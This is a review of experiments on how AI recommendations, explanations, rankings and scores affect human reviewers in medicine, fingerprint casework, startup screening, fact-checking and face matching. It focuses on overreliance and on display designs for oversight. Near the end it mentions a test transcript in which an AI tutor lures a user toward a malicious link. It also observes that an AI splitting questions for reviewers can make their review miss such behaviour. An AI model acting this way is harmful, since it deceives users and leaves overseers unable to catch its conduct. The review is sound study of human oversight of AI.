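Doctors with less specialised training seem more vulnerable to written explanations. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Every participant judged 20 images with each of four displays: the recommendation alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both.

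The displays made no significant difference on average across all images. But when the AI was wrong, doctors were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Adding the heat map seemed to undo the harm from the text, perhaps because it let them check whether the AI was describing the right part of the image.

Three expert radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI was wrong, the more correct explanations did the most harm. Participants who saw the more correct written explanations were about 10% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than participants who saw no explanation. An explanation can be true and still support the wrong diagnosis, for instance by accurately describing a shadow on the lung that is consistent with several diseases. A hospital that screened out explanations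 containing false statements could therefore be left with the most misleading ones.

Participants preferred written explanations. They thought the AI that gave heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one that gave written explanations, although the researchers had made them equally accurate.

### A biased AI whose reasons reveal its bias

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is systematically biased. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI models they used were deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

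Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points over their baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm. Yet they showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

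This result counts against the idea that experts can use explanations to catch a faulty AI. The clinicians surely knew that bone density does not diagnose pneumonia. But the explanations only marked which parts of an image the model used, not how it used them. To recognise the problem, a clinician would have to interpret the marks and know that AI models sometimes rely on irrelevant features.

### Why the results differ

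The expertise that matters is probably skill at the particular task, not general medical training. Xu's medical students and Kayser's non-specialists knew enough to follow an explanation, but perhaps not enough to see what was wrong with it. Explanations have sometimes helped specialists. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. These scores average their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better and 20 did worse.

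Explanations don't always help specialists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The last increase was not statistically significant. Neither this average nor the dermatologists' shows whether the explanations led specialists to miss more of the AI's mistakes.

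Task difficulty limits how much expertise helps. Xu's physicians could rarely name the disease in the photographs, so they had little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion. Kayser's participants only had to judge whether one suggested finding was present, so accepting a bad argument directly lowered their accuracy. This difference in tasks may explain some of the apparent difference between the two groups of doctors.

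How the AI produces its explanations may matter as much as who reads them. In Xu's study, GPT-4V wrote explanations to justify verdicts that another model had already reached, and these were usually factually sound even when the verdict was wrong. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced its step-by-step reasoning and diagnosis together, and every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation, so the radiologists always had a flaw to find when the AI was wrong. Kayser's results suggest this difference might matter, because participants found wrong advice hardest to resist when its explanation was true.

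A person's ability to check a reason also depends on what they know. Anyone can see that a mole's border is uneven, but it takes training to judge whether it is uneven enough to suggest cancer. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' terms, the same explanation takes less effort for a dermatologist to check than for a lay person. Lay people can sometimes check reasons too. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people interpreted written radiology reports with an AI's help. When both they and the AI were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved their judgement towards the right answer, perhaps because they could compare it with the report.

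A hospital therefore can't choose a display by job title alone, because a primary care physician may be an expert on one rash and close to a lay person on the next. Xu and colleagues propose that software give clinicians a brief rationale on routine cases and more evidence, such as similar images, when their initial diagnosis differs from the AI's. The software would need to collect that diagnosis before showing anything, as in the audits that Amoei and colleagues propose.

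## Studies inside real work: fingerprint casework and innovation screening

The physicians and lay people in the experiments described so far knew researchers were testing them, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. People who check a computer's output for a living may behave differently. They know from experience how often the software is right, they get tired, and their mistakes can help convict an innocent person. They may also be less careful than volunteers, since nobody is obviously watching.

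Researchers usually have less control when they study ordinary work. They often don't know which decisions were right, and they can't easily take a tool away from people who need it. Two studies partly got around these problems. In one, researchers planted prepared cases in the work of fingerprint examiners. In the other, people screened real proposals to a startup competition.

### A ranked list as a confidence signal

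When police find a partial fingerprint at a crime scene, an examiner can run it through an automated fingerprint identification system. The software compares the print's features with those of the prints on file, which can number tens of millions, and gives each a similarity score. It lists the highest-scoring candidates in descending order. The examiner compares each candidate with the crime-scene print and decides whether it is a match (an identification), not a match (an exclusion) or inconclusive.

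The order of the software's candidate list works as a confidence signal, even though the software gives no verdict. When a real search succeeds, the true match is usually at the top, so experienced examiners have reason to expect it there. An agency that hid only the scores would leave this signal in place. Rank is cruder than a score, because every list has a first candidate, even when the right person isn't in the database.

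*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether rank and score affect examiners' decisions. The researchers planted 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality in the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who believed these were real cases. Half of the prints came with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The researchers knew the source of every crime-scene print, so they could score every decision, which is rarely possible in a study of real work.

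About half of the lists contained the true match. The researchers varied its position, so that different examiners saw the same pair of prints in different places on the list. They later ran two more experiments of about the same size, using new prints and also altering the scores.

### Rank and missed matches

In the first experiment, examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches, by either excluding them or calling them inconclusive. The table shows the rate for each position. Its numbers of lists are calculated from the published percentages.

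| Position of the true match | Lists | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 304 | 28.3% |
| Eighth (of 10) or fifteenth (of 20) | 304 | 31.3% |
| Last | 304 | 26.3% |

These differences are not statistically significant, and examiners missed no more matches in last place than in first. But they spent significantly longer on the true match when it was first than when it was anywhere else. The gap between first and last place was probably larger than measured, because the time for the last candidate included the extra clicks needed to submit the list.

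Examiners missed more matches when they compared prints quickly, especially lower down the list. If Dror and Wertheim used natural logarithms, their figures imply that halving the time spent on a true match was associated with about 50% higher odds of missing it if it was below first place, and 24% higher odds if it was first. They conclude that the ranking causes examiners to miss matches by shortening their comparisons. That may be right, but the researchers didn't control how long anyone looked. Examiners may have given up quickly on pairs that were hard to match, in which case the difficulty, not the short time, would have caused the misses.

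The third experiment makes the conclusion less secure because it did not reproduce the clearest result of the first. Examiners missed 15.6% of another 1,832 true matches, and the position of the match had no significant effect on the miss rate or on the time they spent. However, this experiment changed scores and positions together, which may have obscured an effect of rank.

### Rank and false identifications

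A false identification is rarer than a missed match but can do more harm. Examiners made 49 in the first experiment, or 0.09% of comparisons. The percentage is low partly because each list adds 10 or 20 comparisons but can contain only one correct identification. The researchers also searched a database of only about 3,000 people's prints, which would contain few close look-alikes compared with a larger one. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings after a search turned up a print very similar to the one from the scene.

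The false identifications clustered on the first two candidates of the list. Some examiners identified a wrong candidate near the top when the true match was further down the same list. Dror and Wertheim take this as evidence that rank itself misled the examiners.

Another possible explanation is that the wrong candidates near the top were also the most similar to the crime-scene print. Dror and Wertheim reply that if similarity were the cause, examiners would have made these errors only on lists without the true match. This reply isn't convincing, because an examiner who works down a list can easily accept a close look-alike before reaching the true match, whatever the rank of either.

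It is also unclear how many of the 49 false identifications were errors of judgement. In 37 cases, the examiner had identified more than one candidate on the same list, which can't be right, and the researchers thought these might be accidental clicks. Excluding them leaves 12 false identifications, still mostly near the top of the list. None of the 12 came from a 20-candidate list that contained the true match. But the exclusion would also remove cases where an examiner accepted a look-alike and then identified the true match as well, so it may have discarded some of the most relevant errors.

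Examiners in this study had to judge every candidate, but some laboratories let examiners stop once they have made an identification. The practical risk from rank is probably greater there, because if the first candidate is a convincing look-alike, the examiner may never see the true match.

### Scores and shuffled lists

In the second experiment, the researchers widened the range of scores on some lists, so the best candidates seemed better and the worst seemed worse. This had no significant effect on how many true matches examiners missed. Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners responded to rank more than to scores.

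Other results suggest that scores mattered too. In the second experiment, examiners missed fewer matches when the score was high, particularly when they compared the prints quickly, and the researchers suspect the examiners were deferring to the score. In the third, examiners spent more time on candidates with higher scores. The study is reasonable evidence that something in the list influences experts during real work, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effects of rank and score.

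In the second experiment, the researchers also shuffled the candidates in some lists. Examiners had about 47% higher odds of missing the true match on these lists. But they still saw scores and had every reason to think the order meant something, and the shuffling roughly halved the average score displayed beside the true match. The result therefore isn't evidence against shuffling. If examiners knew that the order was random and saw no scores, they might spread their attention more evenly.

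Dror and Wertheim say that showing candidates in random order would be very easy, but that it would be premature to recommend any practice on the basis of their study. Rank contains information, and an examiner who gives most attention to the most likely candidates may find more matches per hour. Before hiding rank, an agency would need to know whether the errors this prevents outweigh the matches lost and the extra time spent.

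### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for startups that address social problems. It received more than 2,200 applications in 2024 and usually rejects about half at the first stage. A proposal has to meet five criteria. Three are fairly objective, such as whether the startup has at least a prototype. The other two are more subjective, such as whether the proposal is good enough to be worth an outside judge's time.

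In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people make 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals from a 2024 competition on health equity. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, a recommendation to pass or reject without reasons, and a recommendation with written reasons. The recommendations came from GPT-4, which was given examples of MIT Solve's past decisions.

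The innovation screening experiment used real proposals and real criteria, but it was less like ordinary work than the fingerprint study. Only 72 of the participants were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. All of them knew they were in a study, and an on-screen clock counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal. Even participants who saw no recommendation could open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so the experiment had no group without AI.

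The table shows how often people made the same decision as GPT-4.

| What people saw | AI said pass | AI said reject | All proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 78% | 38% | 54% |
| Bare recommendation | 88% | about 60% | 73% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 88% | about 65% | 75% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation alone, and adding reasons contributed only about two points overall. But when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on one of the two subjective criteria, people followed its recommendation 12 points more often with reasons than without. On the objective criteria, reasons made no significant difference. Lane and colleagues report the same pattern for experts and non-experts.

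The recommendations also made people stricter. The table implies that people passed about 69% of proposals without a recommendation, 60% with a recommendation alone and 57% when it came with reasons. GPT-4 passed only 42%, because the researchers had set its threshold to reject more than half, as the organisers wanted. If a display leads people to follow a strict AI, they will accept fewer weak proposals and reject more good ones, even if it doesn't help them tell the two apart.

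### From an advantage to a paradox

The researchers' view of written reasons became less favourable as they revised the paper. The first version, from 2024, focused on how often people followed the AI. A summary of it for executives, Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, called showing reasons particularly effective, partly because people were more likely to follow the AI when they saw reasons, though it warned that they might do so uncritically. Agreement with an AI doesn't show whether anyone is checking it, as discussed in the first section.

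Later versions compare people's decisions with an expert panel's ratings. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that AI recommendations improved people's decisions whether or not they came with reasons, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. However, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the 2026 revision as finding that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions.

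In both versions, therefore, the reasons did not improve decisions. The versions differ on whether people who saw reasons did better than people who saw no recommendation, although the experiment was the same. The result of that comparison presumably depends on how the researchers analysed the data, so we should treat it as unsettled.

The most worrying result is that people overrode fewer of GPT-4's wrong rejections of good proposals when they saw its reasons. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi says that people overrode these rejections 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, and 40% of the time when they also saw reasons. By these rounded figures, the share of wrong rejections that reviewers accepted tripled, from 20% to 60%.

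A bare recommendation seems to have done little harm on these proposals. Without any recommendation, people passed about 62% of everything GPT-4 rejected, good and bad, so the 80% pass rate for the good ones suggests that people could still recognise them. When reasons were added, many people apparently abandoned a judgement they would otherwise have trusted.

The effect could be even larger in MIT Solve's usual process, in which two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. Suppose both see the same AI output and otherwise decide independently. If the AI rejects a good proposal, both would also reject it, without discussion, about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) when shown only the recommendation and about 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) when also shown reasons.

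However, the fall from 80% to 40% probably comes from very few proposals. Across all of GPT-4's rejections, reasons lowered the override rate by only about 5 points, from 40% to 35%. If reasons cut overrides of wrong rejections by 40 points and didn't change overrides of right ones, only about an eighth of GPT-4's 28 rejections were wrong, which is three or four proposals. About 21 people judged each proposal under each condition, so the result doesn't depend on a handful of people, but it could be due to a few unusually persuasive paragraphs of reasons.

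### A benchmark made of opinions

A rejection in this study counts as wrong if the panel thought the proposal should have advanced. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone about the 2026 revision, reports that the panel had four experts. Nobody knows which of the 48 startups would have succeeded, and four other experts might well have chosen differently.

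Ordinary disagreement among experts is not a serious problem for the comparison between displays, because it adds the same noise to every condition and would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. A bias shared by the panel and GPT-4 would matter more. GPT-4 had learned from MIT Solve's past decisions, so if the panel had similar tastes, the AI would look more accurate than it was, and so would anyone who followed it. If both rejected an unusual proposal, for example, the rejection would count as correct regardless of the proposal's merit.

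De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, also warn that any AI trained on a company's earlier screening decisions will repeat the screeners' biases on a larger scale. They suggest training it on how products did after launch. Those results would also make a better benchmark, but they take years to arrive and exist only for ideas that somebody chose to develop.

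### Why reasons to reject had more effect

Part of the asymmetry arose because people had much more room to move towards rejection. Before they saw any recommendation, they already agreed with 78% of GPT-4's passes but only 38% of its rejections.

That doesn't explain why reasons had an additional effect only on rejections. According to Okoone, the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting a proposal can also feel safer because it commits no money, and a written objection gives the reviewer a ready-made justification.

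The competition's rules probably contributed too. A proposal had to meet all five criteria to pass, so one plausible flaw was enough to argue for rejection. The AI's reasons swayed people only on the subjective criteria, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people check an AI's answer when checking takes little effort. It is easier to check whether a startup has a prototype than whether a proposal is worth a judge's time.

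Mouse-click records offer some support. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen its reasons. Looking at the proposal may have helped them find the AI's mistakes, or people who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more to confirm their doubts.

Whether a push towards rejection is harmful depends on the task. In a startup competition, a good proposal rejected at the first screening is eliminated, but more judges will review a bad one that passes. In fraud detection, extra suspicion may be welcome, and Okoone reports that the researchers think written reasons could be useful there. De Freitas and colleagues recommend withholding the AI's reasons when people screen new ideas. They also suggest having the AI make the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it, which would push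 reviewers towards acceptance.

### Where people look and how they judge

Rank and score seem to influence reviewers mainly by directing their attention. In the first fingerprint experiment, examiners spent longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list, but their conclusions about it hardly changed. Written reasons had more effect on the conclusion because they supplied an argument for it. If two people spent the same time on a proposal and noticed the same weakness, the one who had just read a paragraph about it might consider it more serious.

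The distinction isn't absolute. At MIT Solve, people took about as long per proposal with reasons as without them. Any time they spent reading GPT-4's reasons must therefore have left less time for the proposal itself, and they would have learned from the reasons which parts of it to look at.

Whether reviewers neglect low-ranked candidates or are persuaded by the AI's argument still matters for deciding what to hide. If the main risk is neglect of the bottom of a list, an organisation can shuffle the list, require a minimum time on each candidate, or plant known matches in low positions to check whether reviewers find them. None of these measures would protect a reviewer from a persuasive argument about a single case, because the reviewer may look at the case for long enough and still adopt the AI's view.

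## Experiments that show reviewers only part of the AI's output

A designer who worries about persuasive arguments can hide the AI's argument and show reviewers the rest of its work. An AI has often done something useful before it reaches a verdict, such as finding the right web page, and that might help a reviewer who never sees the verdict. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is the most thorough test of this idea.

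### Nine displays of the same fact-check

The researchers first identified where human ratings could improve on the AI's. Over all 1,918 sentences, a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

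They then looked for a display that would help people with the 280 doubtful sentences. This was a demanding test because the AI judged these sentences less accurately than the raters it was supposed to help. The researchers divided online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's fact-check, along with warnings that it could be misleading. The table compares the results for each display with those of the group that had no help.

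| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasons | More accurate | Worse, but not significantly |
| Evidence, reasons and score | More accurate | Worse, but not significantly |
| Verdict | More accurate | Worse, but not significantly |
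| Verdict and score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasons and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasons, verdict and score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing fact-checks | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results alone did little. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the results, but these raters also spent the longest on each sentence, so they may have read a lot and found little of use.

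When the AI was right about a sentence, raters who also saw the evidence, a short list of quotations, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference. Only this display significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences.

Raters who saw both the reasons and the verdict were the most accurate on sentences the AI got right, at 84% with the confidence score and 86% without it, and the least accurate on sentences it got wrong. Compared with unaided raters, their odds of answering correctly on the sentences the AI got wrong were about 47% lower with the score and 54% lower without it. The group without the score was right on 69.8% of all 280 sentences, which implies about 45% accuracy on those the AI got wrong.

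Showing a verdict with its score also produced overreliance, lowering the odds of a correct answer by about 30% when the AI was wrong (p = 0.042). The estimated reduction for a verdict alone was somewhere between 16% and 29%, and was not significant. Jain and colleagues conclude that people overrely on a verdict when something else accompanies it, but one significant result and one non-significant one don't prove a difference, and the gap between the two displays is at most about one standard error. The study doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe, or that adding a score increases overreliance.

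The benefit of showing evidence is also somewhat uncertain. Its p-value of 0.023 is not very strong, given that it was the best of nine displays compared with the same baseline. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper reports inconsistent accuracy for unaided raters. The results for right and wrong ratings imply 67.4% overall and the appendix gives 67.3%, but one figure gives 69.3%. Evidence raised accuracy to 73.3%, a gain of about 6 points from the first two numbers or 4 from the third. The harm from showing reasons and a verdict is much better established (p < 0.001).

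Paying raters to be accurate did not remove that harm. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67.1%, up from 61.4% without the bonus. But raters who saw the AI's reasons and verdict had 67% lower odds of rating those sentences correctly than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because a route through a wall is easier to spot than a flaw in a fact-check.

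### Why joint error is the better target

The formula from the first section gives the joint error rate and error correlation for three of these displays.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | AI errors that got past the rater | Joint error | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.4% | 38.5% | 15.2% | 0.10 |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 36.0% | 14.2% | 0.17 |
| Evidence, reasons and verdict | 69.8% | about 55% | about 22% | about 0.44 |

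Evidence raised the correlation between the raters' errors and the AI's, but the raters missed slightly fewer of the AI's errors. Evidence mainly removed the raters' errors on sentences the AI got right, as in the first section's example of a harmless rise.

A designer who tried to minimise correlation would therefore reject evidence and leave raters making more mistakes of both kinds. Correlation would fall even further if raters made extra random mistakes on sentences the AI got right. Extra mistakes can't lower the joint error rate, so it is a better measure for a checker to reduce.

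The fall from 15.2% to 14.2% is about three sentences out of 280 and could easily be chance, so it is safer to say that showing the evidence did not raise joint error. Showing the reasons and verdict raised it by about 18 sentences, although overall accuracy was a couple of points higher than with no help.

### Passages compared with explanations

An earlier experiment found much the same pattern with a different AI. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

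A search tool retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-3.5 used them to write an explanation with a verdict. The verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right and the joint error rate calculated from those figures.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 11.2% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 10.1% |
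| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 14.3% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 12.5% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 9.7% |

People who saw only passages had almost the same overall accuracy (73%) as people who saw only an explanation (74%). Those who saw the explanation were faster, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half, but they missed 65% of the AI's errors, compared with 46% for those who saw the passages.

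Giving people both passages and explanations did not clearly combine the advantages of each. People given both took as long as people given only passages, and their accuracy on claims the AI got wrong was between that of the passages-only and explanations-only groups. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that adding passages significantly reduced overreliance on explanations, but their test of that comparison gives p = 0.15. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

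People's accounts of their decisions suggest why the passages helped. Among those who saw only an explanation, the most common reason for rejecting a wrong verdict was that the explanation contradicted itself. Those who also had the passages mostly used them instead. If the explanation of a wrong verdict were consistent, people who saw only the explanation would have no contradiction to alert them to the error.

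Explanations may also discourage people from reading the evidence. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims with an AI's verdict and confidence score, and put two source documents one click away on the same page. 83% of people opened every document when there was no written explanation, compared with 55% to 57% when there was one.

This did not lead to significantly more mistakes. People accepted 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% when an explanation justified the verdict, and 32.1% when it described why the AI was uncertain. But their only alternative to using the verdict was to ask for more research. Asking had no downside for them, which may have made them more cautious than a busy reviewer would be.

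Even so, how easily reviewers can reach the evidence matters. In Warren's experiment, all but three people opened at least one document. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence was on outside websites, people clicked a link in only about a quarter of cases.

### Practised raters gained nothing

The benefit of evidence may not last. Jain and colleagues ran a third round of experiments with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Without help, the raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier round. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the full display, with reasons, verdict and score, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

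This result fits the idea that evidence helps people who wouldn't have found it themselves. A rater who already knows how to search gets little from the AI's quotations and can still be misled by its verdict. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because the people who stayed in the pool may have been the better raters, and some of them also took part in several of the new experiments.

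Practice may also explain much of the gain in the study's best result. Between the second and third rounds, the researchers collected more ratings with the evidence display. A majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought the whole system to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% in the first round without evidence. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, and in the third round the system reached 90.3% with no help for the raters and 90.5% with evidence.

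An organisation with experienced reviewers might do best to show them none of the AI's output. It could test this cheaply by hiding the output on a random sample of cases and comparing the results with those from the other cases.

### Two candidate answers, or a divided task

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) is a follow-up that tested other kinds of partial disclosure on a wider range of questions. The team included Jain but was led by a different Xu from the one in the dermatology study. They used GPT-5-mini as the AI and 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some questions tested reading comprehension or scientific knowledge, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

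On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, some people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others worked on each question after the AI had divided it into smaller subtasks.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
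| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing people two candidate answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues call this asymmetry overreliance, but strictly speaking it isn't, because people did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong. The two p-values also don't show that the effects differ. Based on the published confidence intervals, the difference between the effects is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not significant.

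The answers people gave are better evidence of influence. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Of those answers, 22% were correct, compared with 28.9% when people rejected the suggestions. People who adopted a suggestion may have had less idea of the answer already, so this comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions hurt them. Even so, as with the physicians' diagnoses, people can hide a useful disagreement by replacing their own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer.

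In the subtask version, the AI split each question into about nine parts, answered them all, and asked people for help with any part where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined the answers into a final one. People did about as well as they did with the question alone, whether the AI was right or wrong. The paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the AI's proposed answers, so the result is little evidence of whether hiding those answers helps.

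Subtasks produced no correct majority answer on any of the 17 suspicious-behaviour questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An AI that decides what to ask its reviewers can therefore cause the review to fail without showing them a verdict or an argument.

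### Arguments on both sides

Showing reviewers a case for each answer keeps the AI's reasoning but hides which answer the AI chose. In Jain's experiment, raters saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They did not overrely on the AI, but they also did not benefit when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group, though not significantly below the 67.3% of unaided raters.

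The researchers note that they had not trained their AI to argue both sides, and that this display had twice as much text as the next longest display. Raters may have stopped reading it. A display that people ignore can't cause overreliance, so the absence of overreliance is weak evidence that debate works.

People who saw Si's two-sided explanations were more accurate than people who saw only the claim, whether the AI was right or wrong, and they had the lowest joint error rate in that experiment. Palod's small experiment with two-sided arguments suggested the same benefit. But people who read the passages did at least as well overall. Unlike the passages, two-sided explanations could also include invented facts that made a false claim convincing. For example, GPT-3.5 ranked a baseball manager third in all-time wins instead of fifth.

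In about a quarter of the accounts that Si and colleagues analysed, people said that both explanations supported the same answer, because the AI had failed to argue for the other side. This helped people, but it also revealed the verdict that the display was meant to hide. A more capable AI would presumably argue more convincingly for the wrong side, which would hide its verdict better and make the reviewer's choice harder.

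According to Jain and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, debate has helped mainly when the AI had information that the human judge lacked, such as a long text the judge had not read. Judges who had the same information as the AI gained little, and extra rounds of argument did not help.

### Advice after a first answer

Another way to protect the reviewer's judgement is to delay the AI's output. In the third experiment of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In one condition, they saw the AI's verdict at once. In another, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

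The published rates give the following errors per 1,000 pairs, 75 of which the AI gets wrong.

| | Reviewer wrong, AI wrong | Reviewer wrong, AI right | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict shown at once | 21 | 56 | 77 |
| First answer, before any advice | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| Final answer, after advice on disagreements | 28 | 40 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance. They count the cases where people saw wrong advice and accepted it, which fell from 21 per 1,000 to 9. But this leaves out another 19 per 1,000 where the person's first answer matched the AI's mistake, so the software showed nothing and nobody reconsidered. With those cases included, joint errors by the person and the AI rose from 21 per 1,000 to 28, and the share of AI errors that got past the reviewer rose from about 28% to 38%.

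In a yes-or-no task, this design cannot lower joint error below that of the first answer. If the AI is wrong and the reviewer disagrees, the reviewer must be right, so showing the advice can only do harm. If both are wrong, they agree, and the software shows no advice. The advice can help only when the AI is right. It helped often enough to make the final answers more accurate than the first ones, but it also led people to abandon some correct answers when the AI was wrong, which made them less useful as a check.

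An organisation could avoid this by keeping the first answer and sending disagreements to someone else. At these rates, joint errors would stay at 19 per 1,000, and a second person would have to look at about 154 cases. That may be worthwhile at a border or in a hospital, where missed errors have serious consequences. These estimates are rough because each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition.

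### Output on request

Kokje and colleagues also let people decide when to see the AI's output. In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to reveal the AI's verdict, and did so for 26.5% of pairs. When people revealed the verdict, they tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't, they avoided more of the AI's mistakes but made more of their own. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict was always visible.

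In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a similarity score. They asked for the score on 19.9% of pairs where the verdict was wrong and 12.0% of pairs where it was right. After asking, they agreed with the AI less often than people who saw the score automatically.

People seem to have asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict, so the score itself probably did not cause their scepticism. They seem to have asked for the verdict when they were unsure of their own answer. Either kind of request could be a useful warning sign. If the software recorded these requests, an organisation could send some of those cases to a second reviewer, whatever the first one decided.

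Showing the AI's output only when reviewers ask for it lowers the AI's influence on average, but the AI still influences them in the cases where they are least sure. They are also least able to recognise a wrong verdict in those cases.

### A score that routes cases but stays hidden

Jain used the AI's score to choose which sentences to send to raters, but the evidence display hid both the score and the AI's verdict, so raters had no score to misinterpret.

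Even when the score is hidden, a reviewer who learns that the AI has passed a case to people can infer that it was unsure. Jain's AI had to choose between two ratings, so its confidence could not fall below 0.5. A rater who knows that only sentences scoring 0.62 or lower go to people therefore knows that the score is between 0.5 and 0.62.

This leak is less serious than revealing the verdict, because reviewers learn that the AI is unsure but not which answer it favours. It may even make them more careful. Agarwal and colleagues' results also suggest that the leak has little effect on accuracy, since showing the AI's probability added only 0.2 points once software had taken over the cases where the AI was confident. An organisation that wants to hide the AI's uncertainty as well could mix some confident cases into the reviewers' queue.

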